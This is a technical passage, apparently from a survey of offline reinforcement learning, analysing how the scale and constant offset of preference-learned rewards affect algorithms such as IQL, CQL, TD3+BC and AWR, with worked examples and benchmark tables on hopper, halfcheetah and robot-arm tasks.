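Multiplying the rewards by k multiplies the fitted Q and V by k as well, so the weight becomes exp(kβA). For IQL, then, scaling the rewards is the same as scaling β. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine use β = 3 for the locomotion tasks and cap the weights at 100. With those settings, three actions whose advantages are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 before scaling get these weights:

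| Rewards multiplied by | A = 0.5 | A = 0.25 | A = −0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 (cap) | 100 (cap) | 0.0000003 |

If the data contain the actions with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, and the policy network is flexible enough, the policy will choose the better one 95% of the time with the original rewards. With rewards a tenth of the size, it will do so 57% of the time, compared with 50% in the data. With rewards ten times the original size, the uncapped weight of the best action would be 3.3 million, and the cap applies to every advantage above 0.15 on the original scale. IQL then discards the bad action almost completely but gives the best action and the merely good one the same weight.

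### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the pessimism into the value estimates. CQL fits Q by minimizing

α E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a_data) − target)²]

where a_data is the recorded action and the sum runs over all possible actions. The squared error pulls Q towards the bootstrapped target. The penalty in front of it lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises the values of recorded actions.

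Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler penalty, the average value of the policy's actions minus the average value of the recorded ones. Multiplying the rewards by k multiplies this penalty by k but the squared error by k², which has the same effect on their balance as replacing α with α/k. Shrinking the rewards tenfold is the same as raising α tenfold. Kumar and colleagues prove that this version of CQL maximizes the return estimated from the data minus α/(1 − γ) times a measure of departure from the data, which is another form of the trade-off J − αD. Their theory also implies that α must grow with the size of the largest possible reward to guarantee that CQL doesn't overestimate a policy.

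In a task with one state and two actions that appear equally often in the data, their formula gives a departure of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the policy takes the better action. With α = 1 and a reward gap of 2 between the actions, the objective is highest at p = 75%. Doubling the rewards raises this to 100%, and dividing the original rewards by ten lowers it to 52.5%. Always taking the better action gives the highest return in all three cases.

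For the standard version of CQL, the tenfold rule is only approximate, because the penalty uses exponentials of the action values, and these don't scale in proportion. If two actions have values of 10 and 8, the penalty puts 88% of its downward push on the first and 12% on the second. With values of 1.0 and 0.8, the split is 55% to 45%. Smaller rewards therefore make the penalty relatively stronger and spread it more evenly, instead of concentrating it on the actions with suspiciously high estimates.

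CQL also trains the policy to maximize Q − log π, which includes a bonus for random behaviour that doesn't shrink with the rewards. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) shows that CQL's penalty directly constrains the policy if the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). The penalty then equals the usual imitation loss, −log π(a_data), averaged over the data. Shrinking the values makes this policy both more random and more imitative.

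For continuous control, Kumar and colleagues adjust α automatically during training. The method still depends on the reward scale because it needs a limit on the size of the penalty, and a limit that suits values in the hundreds will be loose for values around 2.

### TD3+BC lets the offset in

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recognized the problem of units and built a correction into their algorithm. TD3+BC takes an existing algorithm, TD3, and adds a term for imitation (behaviour cloning, hence BC). The policy maximizes

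E[λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], with λ = α / mean|Q|

Here π(s) is the action that the policy chooses and a is the recorded one. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference in each component of an action is at most 4, while Q can be any size. Fujimoto and Gu describe the balance as "highly susceptible to the scale of Q", which is why they divide by the mean absolute value of Q over each batch of data. They set α to 2.5. (A larger α gives more weight to reward here, the opposite of its role in CQL.)

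Multiplying the rewards by k multiplies both Q and its mean absolute value by k, so λQ doesn't change. But the mean absolute value also depends on the offset. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.5 can raise it from 100 to 150. λ then falls from 0.025 to 0.017, which cuts the weight on reward by a third. The best policy hasn't changed, but the algorithm behaves as if α were 1.67.

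A negative offset can have the opposite effect. Lowering every value by 50 would halve the mean absolute value and double the weight on reward. If the offset brings the average value close to zero, the mean absolute value depends only on how much values differ between states. λ can then become many times larger, and the policy TD3+BC learns may move far from the data.

Fujimoto and Gu varied α on the benchmark's own rewards and found practically no difference between 2 and 3, but performance began to fall on some datasets at 1 and 4. An effective α of 1.67 would therefore probably do little harm. Preference-learned rewards can lower it much further. Suppose the values in a running dataset are all about 2.2, equivalent to a reward of 0.022 per step forever. A random output bias of 0.06 raises them to 8.2, which has the same effect as lowering α from 2.5 to 0.67, below anything Fujimoto and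 Gu tested.

Dividing by the mean absolute value doesn't remove the influence of rater noise when there is an offset. In the earlier example, careless raters made the fitted differences 2.4 times smaller, which would reduce the 2.2 to 0.9 but leave the bias of 0.06 unchanged. The weight on reward would then be 13% of what it would be without the offset, instead of 27%.

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and extends it into an algorithm called ReBRAC. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) modifies ReBRAC and notes that calculating its version of λ from a different quantity would change the balance between improving the policy and imitating the data. The choice of quantity also determines whether the offset affects λ. If λ were calculated from advantages, the offset would have no effect on it in a task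 that never ends, because the offset cancels in Q − V. But advantages are usually much smaller than values, so α would need to be retuned.

*Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) makes the units explicit by multiplying a unitless tunable number by a measured scale. That scale is the median, over 16 starting states, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimated action values. Adding a constant to every value does not change this gap. But the estimates come from trying 81 different first actions in each state, and a fixed dataset rarely contains more than one action for any exact state.

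### How sensitive are the algorithms in practice?

The clearest measurements come from Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained IQL, CQL and CRR on nine locomotion datasets with and without rescaled rewards. Like IQL, CRR weights recorded actions by an exponential of their advantage. To rescale the rewards, they divided each one by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset and multiplied the result by 1,000. They added no constant, so the rescaling changed the scale but not the offset.

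IQL scored 17.2% lower without the rescaling, or roughly 13 points per dataset. This was the largest of the five big drops reported for changes to IQL's implementation. CQL and CRR scored 8.7% and 8% lower with the rescaling. If a dataset's returns run from 0 to 3,000, the rescaling divides every reward by three. Leaving it out then has the same effect on IQL as raising β from 3 to 9, and applying it to CQL is roughly like tripling α. One would expect these opposite results if each algorithm's usual settings suit the reward scale people normally use with it.

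The experiment can't show how quickly performance falls as the scale moves away from the best one, because it compares only two scales per dataset and the factor between them varies across datasets. The scores are averages of three training runs. Rescaling also changes the size of the numbers that the value network has to learn, so the trade-off may not explain all of the effect.

More recent work offers indirect evidence. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the penalty coefficients of a new offline method and reports these success rates, in per cent:

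| Task | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large maze | 94 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Arranging objects | 72 | 93 | 10 | 6 |
| Button puzzle | 60 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

A fourfold increase from the best setting ruined all three tasks, which shows that an offline method can have a narrow range of workable settings. The experiment varied these coefficients rather than the reward scale, and how closely the two kinds of change match depends on the form of the penalties. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) states that the right weight for staying close to the data "can vary substantially with reward scale", and that researchers therefore often have to search for it again on each task.

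None of these experiments used rewards learned from preferences. No published study appears to have multiplied such rewards by a series of factors while holding the offset, the data and the algorithm's settings fixed.

### Settings tuned for the true rewards

Rater noise, segment length and training time determine the scale of a learned reward, and researchers rarely choose any of them with the offline algorithm in mind. When careless raters shrink the fitted reward differences by a factor of 2.4, IQL behaves as if β had dropped from 3 to 1.3, and CQL behaves roughly as if α were 2.4 times larger. If raters agree 90% of the time on both 25-step and 200-step segments, the longer segments give per-step differences one eighth the size, which is equivalent to lowering β from 3 to less than 0.4.

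Training a reward model for longer increases the scale of its rewards when the labels are consistent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows this in a reward model trained on graded judgments of language-model responses. The rewards kept growing during training unless the loss included a penalty to limit them. If a reward model for control tasks behaves the same way, longer training will make IQL greedier and CQL less cautious, even if the model ranks behaviour no better than before.

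Hyperparameters that worked with the true rewards may therefore not work with learned ones. Even with the benchmark's own rewards, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine used β = 10 for the mazes and 0.5 for two sets of manipulation tasks, though the tasks differ in more than reward scale. If a learned reward is 0.022 lower for stumbling than for hopping, an action that makes the robot stumble for ten steps has an advantage of about −0.21. With β = 3, IQL still gives that action a weight of 0.53, so the policy would copy many such mistakes.

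Small rewards alone are unlikely to explain why CQL scored only 1.8 on hopper medium-replay with learned rewards in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Rewards that are too small should push CQL towards imitation, and plain imitation of that dataset scored 18 in the comparison by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine and 45 in the one by Kang, Ma and colleagues. An offset that made falling attractive could produce a score as low as 1.8, although nothing in the experiment confirms that this happened.

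Researchers can tune the settings again for the learned rewards, and Kang, Ma and colleagues recommend trying each new algorithm with and without rescaling. But comparing the results requires running the trained policies, which, as Fujimoto and Gu point out, defeats the purpose of offline learning. On a benchmark, the hidden true reward can at least be used to score each attempt. People who collect preferences because their task has no reward would have to judge the trained policies themselves.

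## Why can a wrong constant go unnoticed on offline benchmarks?

On some benchmarks, an offline algorithm scores about as well with a constant reward as with the true one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, overwrote the rewards of 17 datasets, first with zeros and then with each dataset's average reward. Neither version contains information about the task, and the two differ only by a constant, so comparing them directly tests the effect of the offset.

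Their main results use Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). Like IQL, it imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, but it calculates the advantage from the return that actually followed in the recording. The table gives its hopper scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true rewards gets 100. The last column covers rewards learned from scripted comparisons, with five ways of choosing which pairs to label:

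| Hopper dataset | All zeros | Average reward everywhere | Learned rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 10 | 106 | 65–87 |
| Medium-replay | 91 | 108 | 95–104 |
| Medium | 83 | 104 | 89–94 |
| Medium-expert | 94 | 99 | 81–90 |
| Expert | 74 | 108 | 69–122 |

Using the average reward as a constant worked better than using zero on all five datasets, and better than every learned reward on four of them. The average is positive because hopper's true reward includes 1 for every step on which the robot stays up. A positive constant gives longer recordings higher returns, so AWR gives their actions more weight, while a negative constant makes it favour shorter recordings. Shin and colleagues write that "a terminal state will leak information" about which behaviour is good.

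Even a small constant can have a large effect. Suppose one recording continues for 60 steps after a certain state and another for 200. At γ = 0.99 their discounted lengths are 45 and 87, so an offset of 0.06 per step makes the longer recording's return 2.5 higher. If AWR's temperature is 1, the action that led to the longer recording gets about 12 times the weight of the other. With an offset of −0.06, the action that led to the shorter recording gets 12 times the weight instead.

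On halfcheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the average reward did slightly better than zero on three datasets and worse on two. The other three algorithms gave less consistent results on hopper, where the average reward did better than zero in 9 of 15 comparisons. Each score is an average of three runs, so the small differences mean little. Some of the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance, such as CQL's return on hopper medium-replay, which was 564 with zeros, 1,970 with the average reward and 2,484 with the true rewards.

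A constant can also match the true rewards because the algorithm performs poorly with both. On halfcheetah's expert data, AWR reached a return of 468 with the true rewards and 511 with their average, while another algorithm in the same study reached 11,329 with the true rewards. AWR's similar returns are therefore not evidence that the task can be learned without rewards.

Shin and colleagues looked for tasks on which a learned reward could make a difference, a search they began in their 2021 preprint, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. For each dataset, they considered three alternatives to the true rewards: two constant rewards and a random policy. They measured how far the best and worst alternatives fell short of the true rewards, then divided the best one's shortfall by the worst one's. They set the threshold at 20% and kept two mazes (87% and 86%), a traffic-merging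 task (58%), a simulated kitchen (25%) and halfcheetah's random data (20%). They excluded hopper because none of its datasets exceeded 1.2%.

This filter is suitable for testing whether rewards rank behaviour correctly, but it discards the tasks where the offset matters most. Halfcheetah episodes never end early, and each maze dataset is one continuous recording. For a new pole-balancing task, Shin and colleagues also removed the usual ending so that every episode runs for 200 steps.

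### Staying inside the data

AWR's bias toward longer recordings explains why a positive constant can work, but not why zero or negative rewards can also give good results. Li, Misra and colleagues studied these cases in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents on tasks that included 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World robot-arm tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1.

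The experiments used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, while IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target return and has no explicit pessimism.

A small grid world shows the mechanism: an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings in which the agent touched lava stopped early, the others ran to the time limit, and an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The pessimistic algorithm starts from the lowest possible values and raises them only where the data justify it. When a recording stops early, there is no data on what comes next, so the algorithm treats it as if the worst possible outcome followed. It learned the same policy with all three wrong rewards, which was to go to the key. Plain imitation failed because it copies each recorded action regardless of where the recording leads.

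Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward is in the data, subject to the constraint that the policy never reaches a state and action missing from the data. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if the policies that satisfy the constraint are good.

Length bias in a dataset can hide a wrong constant. In hopper medium, a trajectory's return is almost proportional to its length, because the robots that fell early also travelled less far. A policy that stays close to this data for a long time therefore has to keep hopping. The length bias is weaker in the medium-replay datasets, which mix the behaviour of many policies, and halfcheetah has none.

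Unlike survival bias, which requires positive rewards, the survival instinct can keep a robot upright even when every reward is negative, because the algorithm assigns low values outside the data. Length bias is a property of the recordings and doesn't depend on the rewards or the algorithm.

### Why the falls had to go

For hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls before training with wrong rewards. A termination flag adds an absorbing state to the data. If the flag marks a fall, the agent can stay within the data forever by falling over, and the constraint no longer rules this out. (They deleted the whole transition because the D4RL files contain only a placeholder for the state after a fall.)

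Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this deletion. Their ATAC and PSPI settings put a lower limit on the value targets of 2/(1 − γ) times the lowest reward or −1, whichever is lower. At γ = 0.99, the limit is −200 for zero rewards and −600 if the lowest reward is −3. Suppose that the algorithm assigns this lowest value to everything outside the data. One robot falls after 60 steps and another hops forever, and both get the same reward on every step:

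| Reward per step | Falls in the data? | Value of falling after 60 steps | Value of never falling |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Deleted | −109 | 0 |
| −0.06 | Deleted | −112 | −6 |
| −3 | Deleted | −464 | −300 |
| 0 | Kept | 0 | 0 |
| −0.06 | Kept | −2.7 | −6 |
| −3 | Kept | −136 | −300 |

When the falls are deleted, hopping is better than falling at all three reward levels. A more negative offset doesn't change this, because the lower limit drops along with the rewards. When the falls are kept, hopping and falling tie at zero reward, and falling is better at either negative reward. A good hopper gets roughly −3 per step when the true reward is negated.

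The deletion therefore stops an offset from changing the best behaviour on hopper, because a constant shifts every value in the remaining data equally, as in a task that never ends. The hopper and walker2d results do not show that offsets are harmless in relabelled datasets that keep their terminations, as they usually do.

### How much of the effect is due to the rewards?

Li and colleagues also trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL with the true rewards on data without the falls. This separates the effect of the wrong rewards from the effect of the deletion. The table gives average episode lengths in steps, with normalised scores in brackets, over ten training runs:

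| Dataset and algorithm | True rewards, falls kept | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 79 (6) | 567 (19) | 714 (23) | 553 (18) | 959 (31) |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 808 (85) | 840 (88) | 1,000 (94) | 999 (92) | 998 (92) |
| Hopper medium-replay, PSPI | 1,000 (101) | 1,000 (99) | 1,000 (32) | 996 (47) | 1,000 (31) |
| Hopper medium-replay, IQL | 599 (61) | 101 (6) | 223 (17) | 22 (2) | 88 (4) |
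| Hopper expert, IQL | 993 (110) | 238 (24) | 608 (67) | 659 (74) | 440 (49) |
| Hopper expert, CQL | 907 (101) | 18 (1) | 19 (1) | 20 (1) | 603 (66) |

In the first row, ATAC kept the hopper up for 79 steps with the true rewards, 714 with zeros and 959 with negated rewards. But deleting the falls alone raised the true-reward figure to 567. The remaining gap between 567 and 714 is within the noise, since the standard errors are 145 and 120. Only the negated rewards gave clearly longer episodes than the true rewards on the same data.

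Those robots were probably standing almost still. Staying up for 959 steps earns about 959 in true reward, a little under a third of an expert's return, which matches their score of 31. PSPI's scores of 32 and 31 on medium-replay have the same explanation, as its robots stayed up for the full 1,000 steps but hardly moved forward. With the true rewards, they scored about 100. Hopper medium is different because the score with zero rewards was 94, which requires real hopping, while the recorded policy scored only 44.

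The second column, with the falls deleted, also helps explain the failures. On hopper medium-replay, bad rewards alone may not explain why IQL dropped from 599 steps with the true rewards to 22 with random ones, because with the falls deleted it managed only 101 steps even with the true rewards, and did better with zeros. On hopper expert, the deletion alone cut IQL from 993 steps to 238 and CQL from 907 to 18. On walker2d expert, it made almost no difference to either algorithm, as expected, because those recordings average 999 of a possible 1,000 steps and contain hardly any falls.

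Li and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping becomes less stable without terminations. This is consistent with the fact that only terminal targets tie the values to zero. ATAC and PSPI lost little performance on most datasets, perhaps because their value targets are limited. Deleting the terminations is therefore not a safe way to make IQL and CQL insensitive to the offset on hopper data.

The way the settings were chosen also makes the wrong rewards look better. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of an algorithm's pessimism and kept the one with the best true score in two trial runs, except for the decision transformer, which had nothing to tune. For ATAC on hopper medium-replay, the chosen coefficient was 100 with the true rewards, 1 with zeros and 0.1 with negated rewards, where a lower number gives pessimism more weight. The reported scores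 come from fresh runs, but someone without the true reward could not have chosen the settings this way. The results show how well a suitable amount of pessimism can compensate for bad rewards, though most users could not count on finding that amount.

### Halfcheetah shows bad rewards but hides bad constants

Without length bias, useless rewards are easy to detect. On halfcheetah medium, plain imitation scored 42, and the five algorithms scored between 39 and 43 with zero rewards. With the true rewards, all except the decision transformer scored between 49 and 57. On medium-expert, ATAC scored 92 with the true rewards, 46 with zeros and 41 with negated rewards. A policy can run in many different ways while staying within those data, and the constraint to stay within them doesn't favour the fast ways.

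The expert dataset is an exception. ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all scored between 88 and 94 on it with the wrong rewards, because a policy that stays within expert data behaves like an expert. Shin and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for good results on expert datasets.

Halfcheetah can show that a reward model ranks behaviour badly, but not that its offset is wrong. The offset can matter a great deal on hopper, but there length bias and pessimism can produce a good score without a good reward. Hopper's scoring also helps hide a wrong offset. Its designers built a constant of +1 per step into the true reward, so the score rises the longer the robot stays up. A learned reward that is too high on every step pushes the policy too strongly towards the same behaviour.

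### When the ending is a success

The robot-arm experiments come closer to testing the offset, because Li and colleagues kept the terminations there. Every episode in the original tasks lasts 500 steps, but they changed the tasks so that reaching the goal ends the episode, and rescaled the true reward to run from −1 to 0. Failed attempts stop at the time limit. Each dataset has 110 recordings, 10 from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added to its actions.

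Random rewards between 0 and 1 average 0.5 per step and contain no information, so replacing zeros with random numbers is much like adding an offset of 0.5. That offset favours wandering. At the discount factor of 0.998 used here, wandering forever is worth 250, while reaching the goal in 100 steps is worth 45. The negated rewards are also between 0 and 1, so they favour wandering too. The success rates for inserting a peg into a hole, in per cent, were:

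| Algorithm | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATAC | 82 | 88 | 83 | 92 |
| PSPI | 75 | 73 | 92 | 91 |
| IQL | 60 | 61 | 34 | 11 |

Plain imitation succeeded 58% of the time. IQL did about as well with zero rewards, because all its advantages are then zero and it becomes plain imitation. Its success rate dropped sharply when the rewards favoured wandering. ATAC and PSPI did well with every reward. Wandering leads to the end of a 500-step recording, beyond which there are no data, while success leads to an absorbing state that the data contain. The two algorithms' pessimism therefore favours finishing, and in this task it outweighed the survival bias.

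A researcher who tested only ATAC on this task would have no reason to suspect that the rewards were too high. IQL users would also miss the error on other tasks. IQL's success rate at opening a drawer was 84% with zero rewards, 73% with random rewards and 52% with negated rewards, but its success rate at reaching for a target stayed between 57% and 59% with all three. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constant, because random rewards also add noise and negated rewards also reverse the ranking of steps.

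This protection depends on whether episodes end in success or failure. In these tasks the absorbing state is the goal, so a pessimistic algorithm, which favors states where it can remain within the data, will head for the goal. In a hopper dataset with its terminations intact, the absorbing state is the fall. Pessimism then gives no reason to avoid falling, so whether staying up is optimal depends on the sign and size of the rewards.

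### What would reveal an offset error?

Researchers who learn rewards from preferences know of this work. For example, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it. But the locomotion datasets are still standard tests, and *PrefMoE* used them in 2026.

Li and colleagues propose training every algorithm with wrong rewards as well as the true ones. To measure how much the data help, they divide the best possible return by the gap between it and the worst return obtained with wrong rewards. When this value is high, a good score on the dataset is little evidence that the reward was right. With normalised scores and 100 as the best possible return, the value for ATAC is about 12 on hopper medium and 1.9 on hopper medium-replay.

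This check would not catch an offset error by itself, because it replaces the whole reward and, on hopper and walker2d, deletes the falls. A benchmark can reveal a wrong constant only if the policy can end episodes early or prolong them, and the data has correct termination flags. The data should include long bad episodes and short good ones, so that a policy that stays within the data can still choose when to stop.

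Testing on one task is not enough, because an offset that is too high looks like an improvement wherever longer episodes score better, as in Hopper. Hopper should be paired with a task such as AntMaze, where the episode should end at the goal, much like the paired tasks in *DERAIL*. Halfcheetah would be a useful control, because a constant can change its score only through the learning algorithm or a wrong termination flag.

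The researchers would then train on the same learned rewards with several negative and positive constants added, and report episode lengths next to scores. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps and one that hops well but falls after 300 can have similar scores, although they suggest opposite errors in the offset. The researchers should keep the algorithm's pessimism fixed across the constants, because tuning it again for each one using the true score may hide the error.

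## How are relabelled rewards normalised, and does it help?

Researchers rarely pass a reward model's raw outputs straight to the offline algorithm. They usually normalise them first, mainly to give the rewards a scale that suits the algorithm. Most recipes subtract one number from every reward and divide by another:

r′ = (r − m) / s

Dividing by s changes only the scale of the rewards. Subtracting m also changes the value of ending an episode, because the reward in the absorbing state stays at zero. A step before the end whose original reward was m now has a reward of zero too, so ending the episode becomes exactly as good as earning an original reward of m on every step forever.

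### The common recipes

| Recipe | m | s | Ending is as good as repeating forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean, unit variance | average reward | standard deviation | an average step |
| Min-max to [0, 1] | lowest reward | highest minus lowest | the worst step |
| Min-max to [−1, 0] | highest reward | highest minus lowest | the best step |
| Return range | 0 | (highest return − lowest return) / 1,000 | a step with a raw reward of 0 |
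| AntMaze shift | 1 | 1 | a step with a raw reward of 1 |

Christiano and colleagues used the first recipe, normalising rewards to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation. The choice of mean can change whether an agent benefits from ending an episode early. This was not a problem in their experiments, where episodes did not end early, but most relabelled hopper and walker2d datasets contain episodes that do.

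Kostrikov, Nair and Levine used the last two recipes for IQL. On the locomotion tasks, they divided rewards by the return range, the rescaling that Kang, Ma and colleagues later tested. In AntMaze, they subtracted 1, which turns the true rewards of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere into 0 and −1. Both recipes were sensible for the benchmark's own rewards. In AntMaze, for example, penalising every step away from the goal encourages the agent to reach it, which is the task.

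A learned reward of 1 has no such meaning. If the learned rewards in a maze lie between −0.1 and 0.1, subtracting 1 moves them to between −1.1 and −0.9. Each extra step then lowers the total reward by about 1, five times the 0.2 difference between the best and worst steps, so the length of the route outweighs nearly everything the raters judged. Any learned rewards above 1 stay positive after the shift and still favour wandering.

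Lee and colleagues bounded the rewards in PEBBLE with tanh. According to Choi and colleagues, people use this bound to align the scales of the models in an ensemble. The bound does not determine the offset, so the value of ending an episode is also left undetermined.

Another method applies when only part of a dataset has rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, the lowest possible reward in their setting, and reported that this can work well without a reward model. The method relies on zero being the minimum. Standardising the labelled rewards to zero mean makes zero the average reward, so it is no longer a cautious guess for unlabelled transitions.

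### One dataset under six treatments

Suppose a hopper dataset contains two recordings. In trajectory A, the robot hops until the time limit of 1,000 steps, with a learned reward of 0.5 per step. In trajectory B, it falls after 100 steps, with a learned reward of 0.4 per step. Over all 1,100 steps, the mean reward is 0.491 and the standard deviation is 0.029.

The last two columns of the table compare two other behaviours at γ = 0.99. One is a slightly uneven gait that earns 0.48 per step before normalisation and never falls. The other takes a single step as bad as those in B and falls at once.

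| Treatment | Step of A | Step of B | Return of the uneven gait | Return of falling at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 48 | 0.4 |
| Zero mean, unit variance | 0.32 | −3.16 | −38 | −3.2 |
| Min-max to [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Min-max to [−1, 0] | 0 | −1 | −20 | −1 |
| Return range | 1.09 | 0.87 | 104 | 0.9 |
| Return range, after subtracting 0.5 | 0 | −10 | −200 | −10 |

Hopping forever exactly as in A is the best behaviour in every row. But a trained policy may not copy A exactly, and under three of the six treatments it would do better to fall immediately than to hop slightly unevenly. The comparisons give no basis for choosing among the treatments, because they differ only in offset and scale.

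Standardising removes the arbitrary offset. If the reward model adds 7 to every reward, the average also rises by 7 and the standardised rewards stay the same. But the value of ending an episode then depends on which recordings are in the dataset. With only two reward levels, the standardised rewards are √(100/1,000) = 0.32 and −√(1,000/100) = −3.16, whatever the original levels were. If the dataset contained five recordings like B instead of one, the average would drop to 0.467 and the uneven gait would have a return of about +28. That is higher than the return for falling, so the ranking would reverse even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

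Min-max normalisation also removes the offset, but it depends on the most extreme step in the data. If the network outputs −0.5 for one odd transition, min-max to [0, 1] gives steps of A and B rewards of 1 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 0. The gap between good and bad hopping shrinks tenfold, and ending becomes as bad as a step that occurs once in the whole dataset. Choosing between the two min-max ranges also requires knowledge of the task. Making an ending as bad as the worst step suits hopper, where episodes end early only in a fall, while making it as good as the best step suits a task that ends in success.

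### Dividing by the wrong number

Dividing rewards by the return range works well when all trajectories have the same length. The offset then adds the same amount to every return, so it cancels when the lowest return is subtracted from the highest. The divisor is the gap in average reward per step between the best and worst trajectories, and dividing by it removes the arbitrary scale, as it does on halfcheetah.

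When lengths differ, the offset changes the divisor. For the two hopper recordings, an offset of c changes the difference between the returns of A and B from 460 to 460 + 900c:

| Offset added first | Return of A | Return of B | Multiplier | Gap between steps of A and B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +0.5 | 1,000 | 90 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 500 | 40 | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −10 | 100 | 10 |
| −0.6 | −100 | −20 | 12.5 | 1.25 |

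The recipe is meant to standardise the scale, but here the arbitrary offset changes it by a factor of up to 90. A larger scale has the same effect on IQL as a larger β, so IQL's greediness also depends on the offset. In the last row, the recording that ends in a fall counts as the best trajectory. Dividing by a positive number also cannot change a reward's sign, so if the offset has made the reward for steady hopping negative, it stays negative.

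Running IQL with its usual preprocessing on relabelled hopper or walker2d data applies this recipe to the learned rewards. The step is easy to overlook because it is in the policy-learning code, not the reward model.

Dividing by the average reward is worse. Suppose two steps have rewards of 0.06 and 0.04. Their average is 0.05, so they become 1.2 and 0.8. An offset of −0.051 would change the original rewards to 0.009 and −0.011, with an average of −0.001. Dividing by that average gives −9 and 11, which reverses the raters' preference and widens the gap from 0.4 to 20.

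*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) tests this kind of division on a maze task. The method learns a separate reward function for each type of user, and these functions can have very different scales. Dividing each user type's rewards by their mean over a sample of states gave highly biased rewards and was "catastrophic for the method". Dividing all rewards by the largest reward in the dataset worked decently, but the paper calls such scaling unprincipled and got a higher success rate with its own way of estimating normalised rewards. Given the arithmetic, averages close to zero or below it are a likely cause of the failure, though the experiment didn't measure how much they contributed.

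### Keeping the rewards above zero

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct report of trouble with episode endings. It proposes a reward model that takes into account what happens later in a segment, and compares it with the standard model and Preference Transformer. For hopper and walker2d, Gao, Fang and colleagues passed the output of every reward model through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the trained policies' performance "severely deteriorates" on some of the locomotion tasks.

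Gao and colleagues suspect that negative rewards lead the agent to end the episode by choosing dangerous actions that are missing from the data. They connect this to the survival instinct, but the incentive they describe comes from the sign of the rewards and is the opposite of survival bias. Unusually, they chose the reward range according to how episodes end, and left the outputs unbounded on the tasks they describe as having no terminations.

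ReLU guarantees that no live step is worse than having ended. It doesn't settle how much better a live step is, because adding 5 to every reward still leaves all predicted choices unchanged and all rewards positive. (ReLU has no upper limit, although the description in the paper mentions a range from 0 to 1.) It also changes how the reward model trains. With a linear output, the comparisons never move the output bias b. With ReLU, only steps with positive outputs respond to b, so the gradient for one labelled pair becomes

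∂loss/∂b = (P − y)(n₁ − n₀)/τ

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of steps with positive outputs in the two segments. If the preferred segment has more such steps, as one would expect, training raises b and pushes all the rewards further above zero. The push stops once every output is positive. The resulting offset is at least on the safe side for hopper, but it depends on the activation function rather than on anything the raters said about falling.

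Gao and colleagues report the deterioration in words rather than scores. The nearest thing to a measurement is their comparison with the scores that Kim and colleagues had published. Both groups used the same human labels and trained policies with IQL:

| Dataset | Simple model, Kim | Simple model, Gao | Transformer, Kim | Transformer, Gao |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper medium-replay | 12 | 64 | 85 | 77 |
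| Hopper medium-expert | 58 | 86 | 69 | 79 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 72 | 70 | 71 | 64 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 108 | 91 | 110 | 102 |
| Average | 62 | 78 | 84 | 81 |

Preference Transformer beat the simple reward model by an average of 21 points in the original results, but by only 3 in the new ones. The simple model's score on hopper medium-replay rose by more than 50 points, as one would expect if the original rewards had made falling attractive. However, it didn't improve on walker2d, and the two groups' code may differ in many other ways. Scores also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 on hopper medium-replay. Still, when two implementations of the same baseline differ this much, a published comparison between reward models may partly reflect how each group processed the rewards. Gao and colleagues seem to have reached a similar conclusion, as they print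 both sets of scores because choices such as reward normalisation can have a significant effect.

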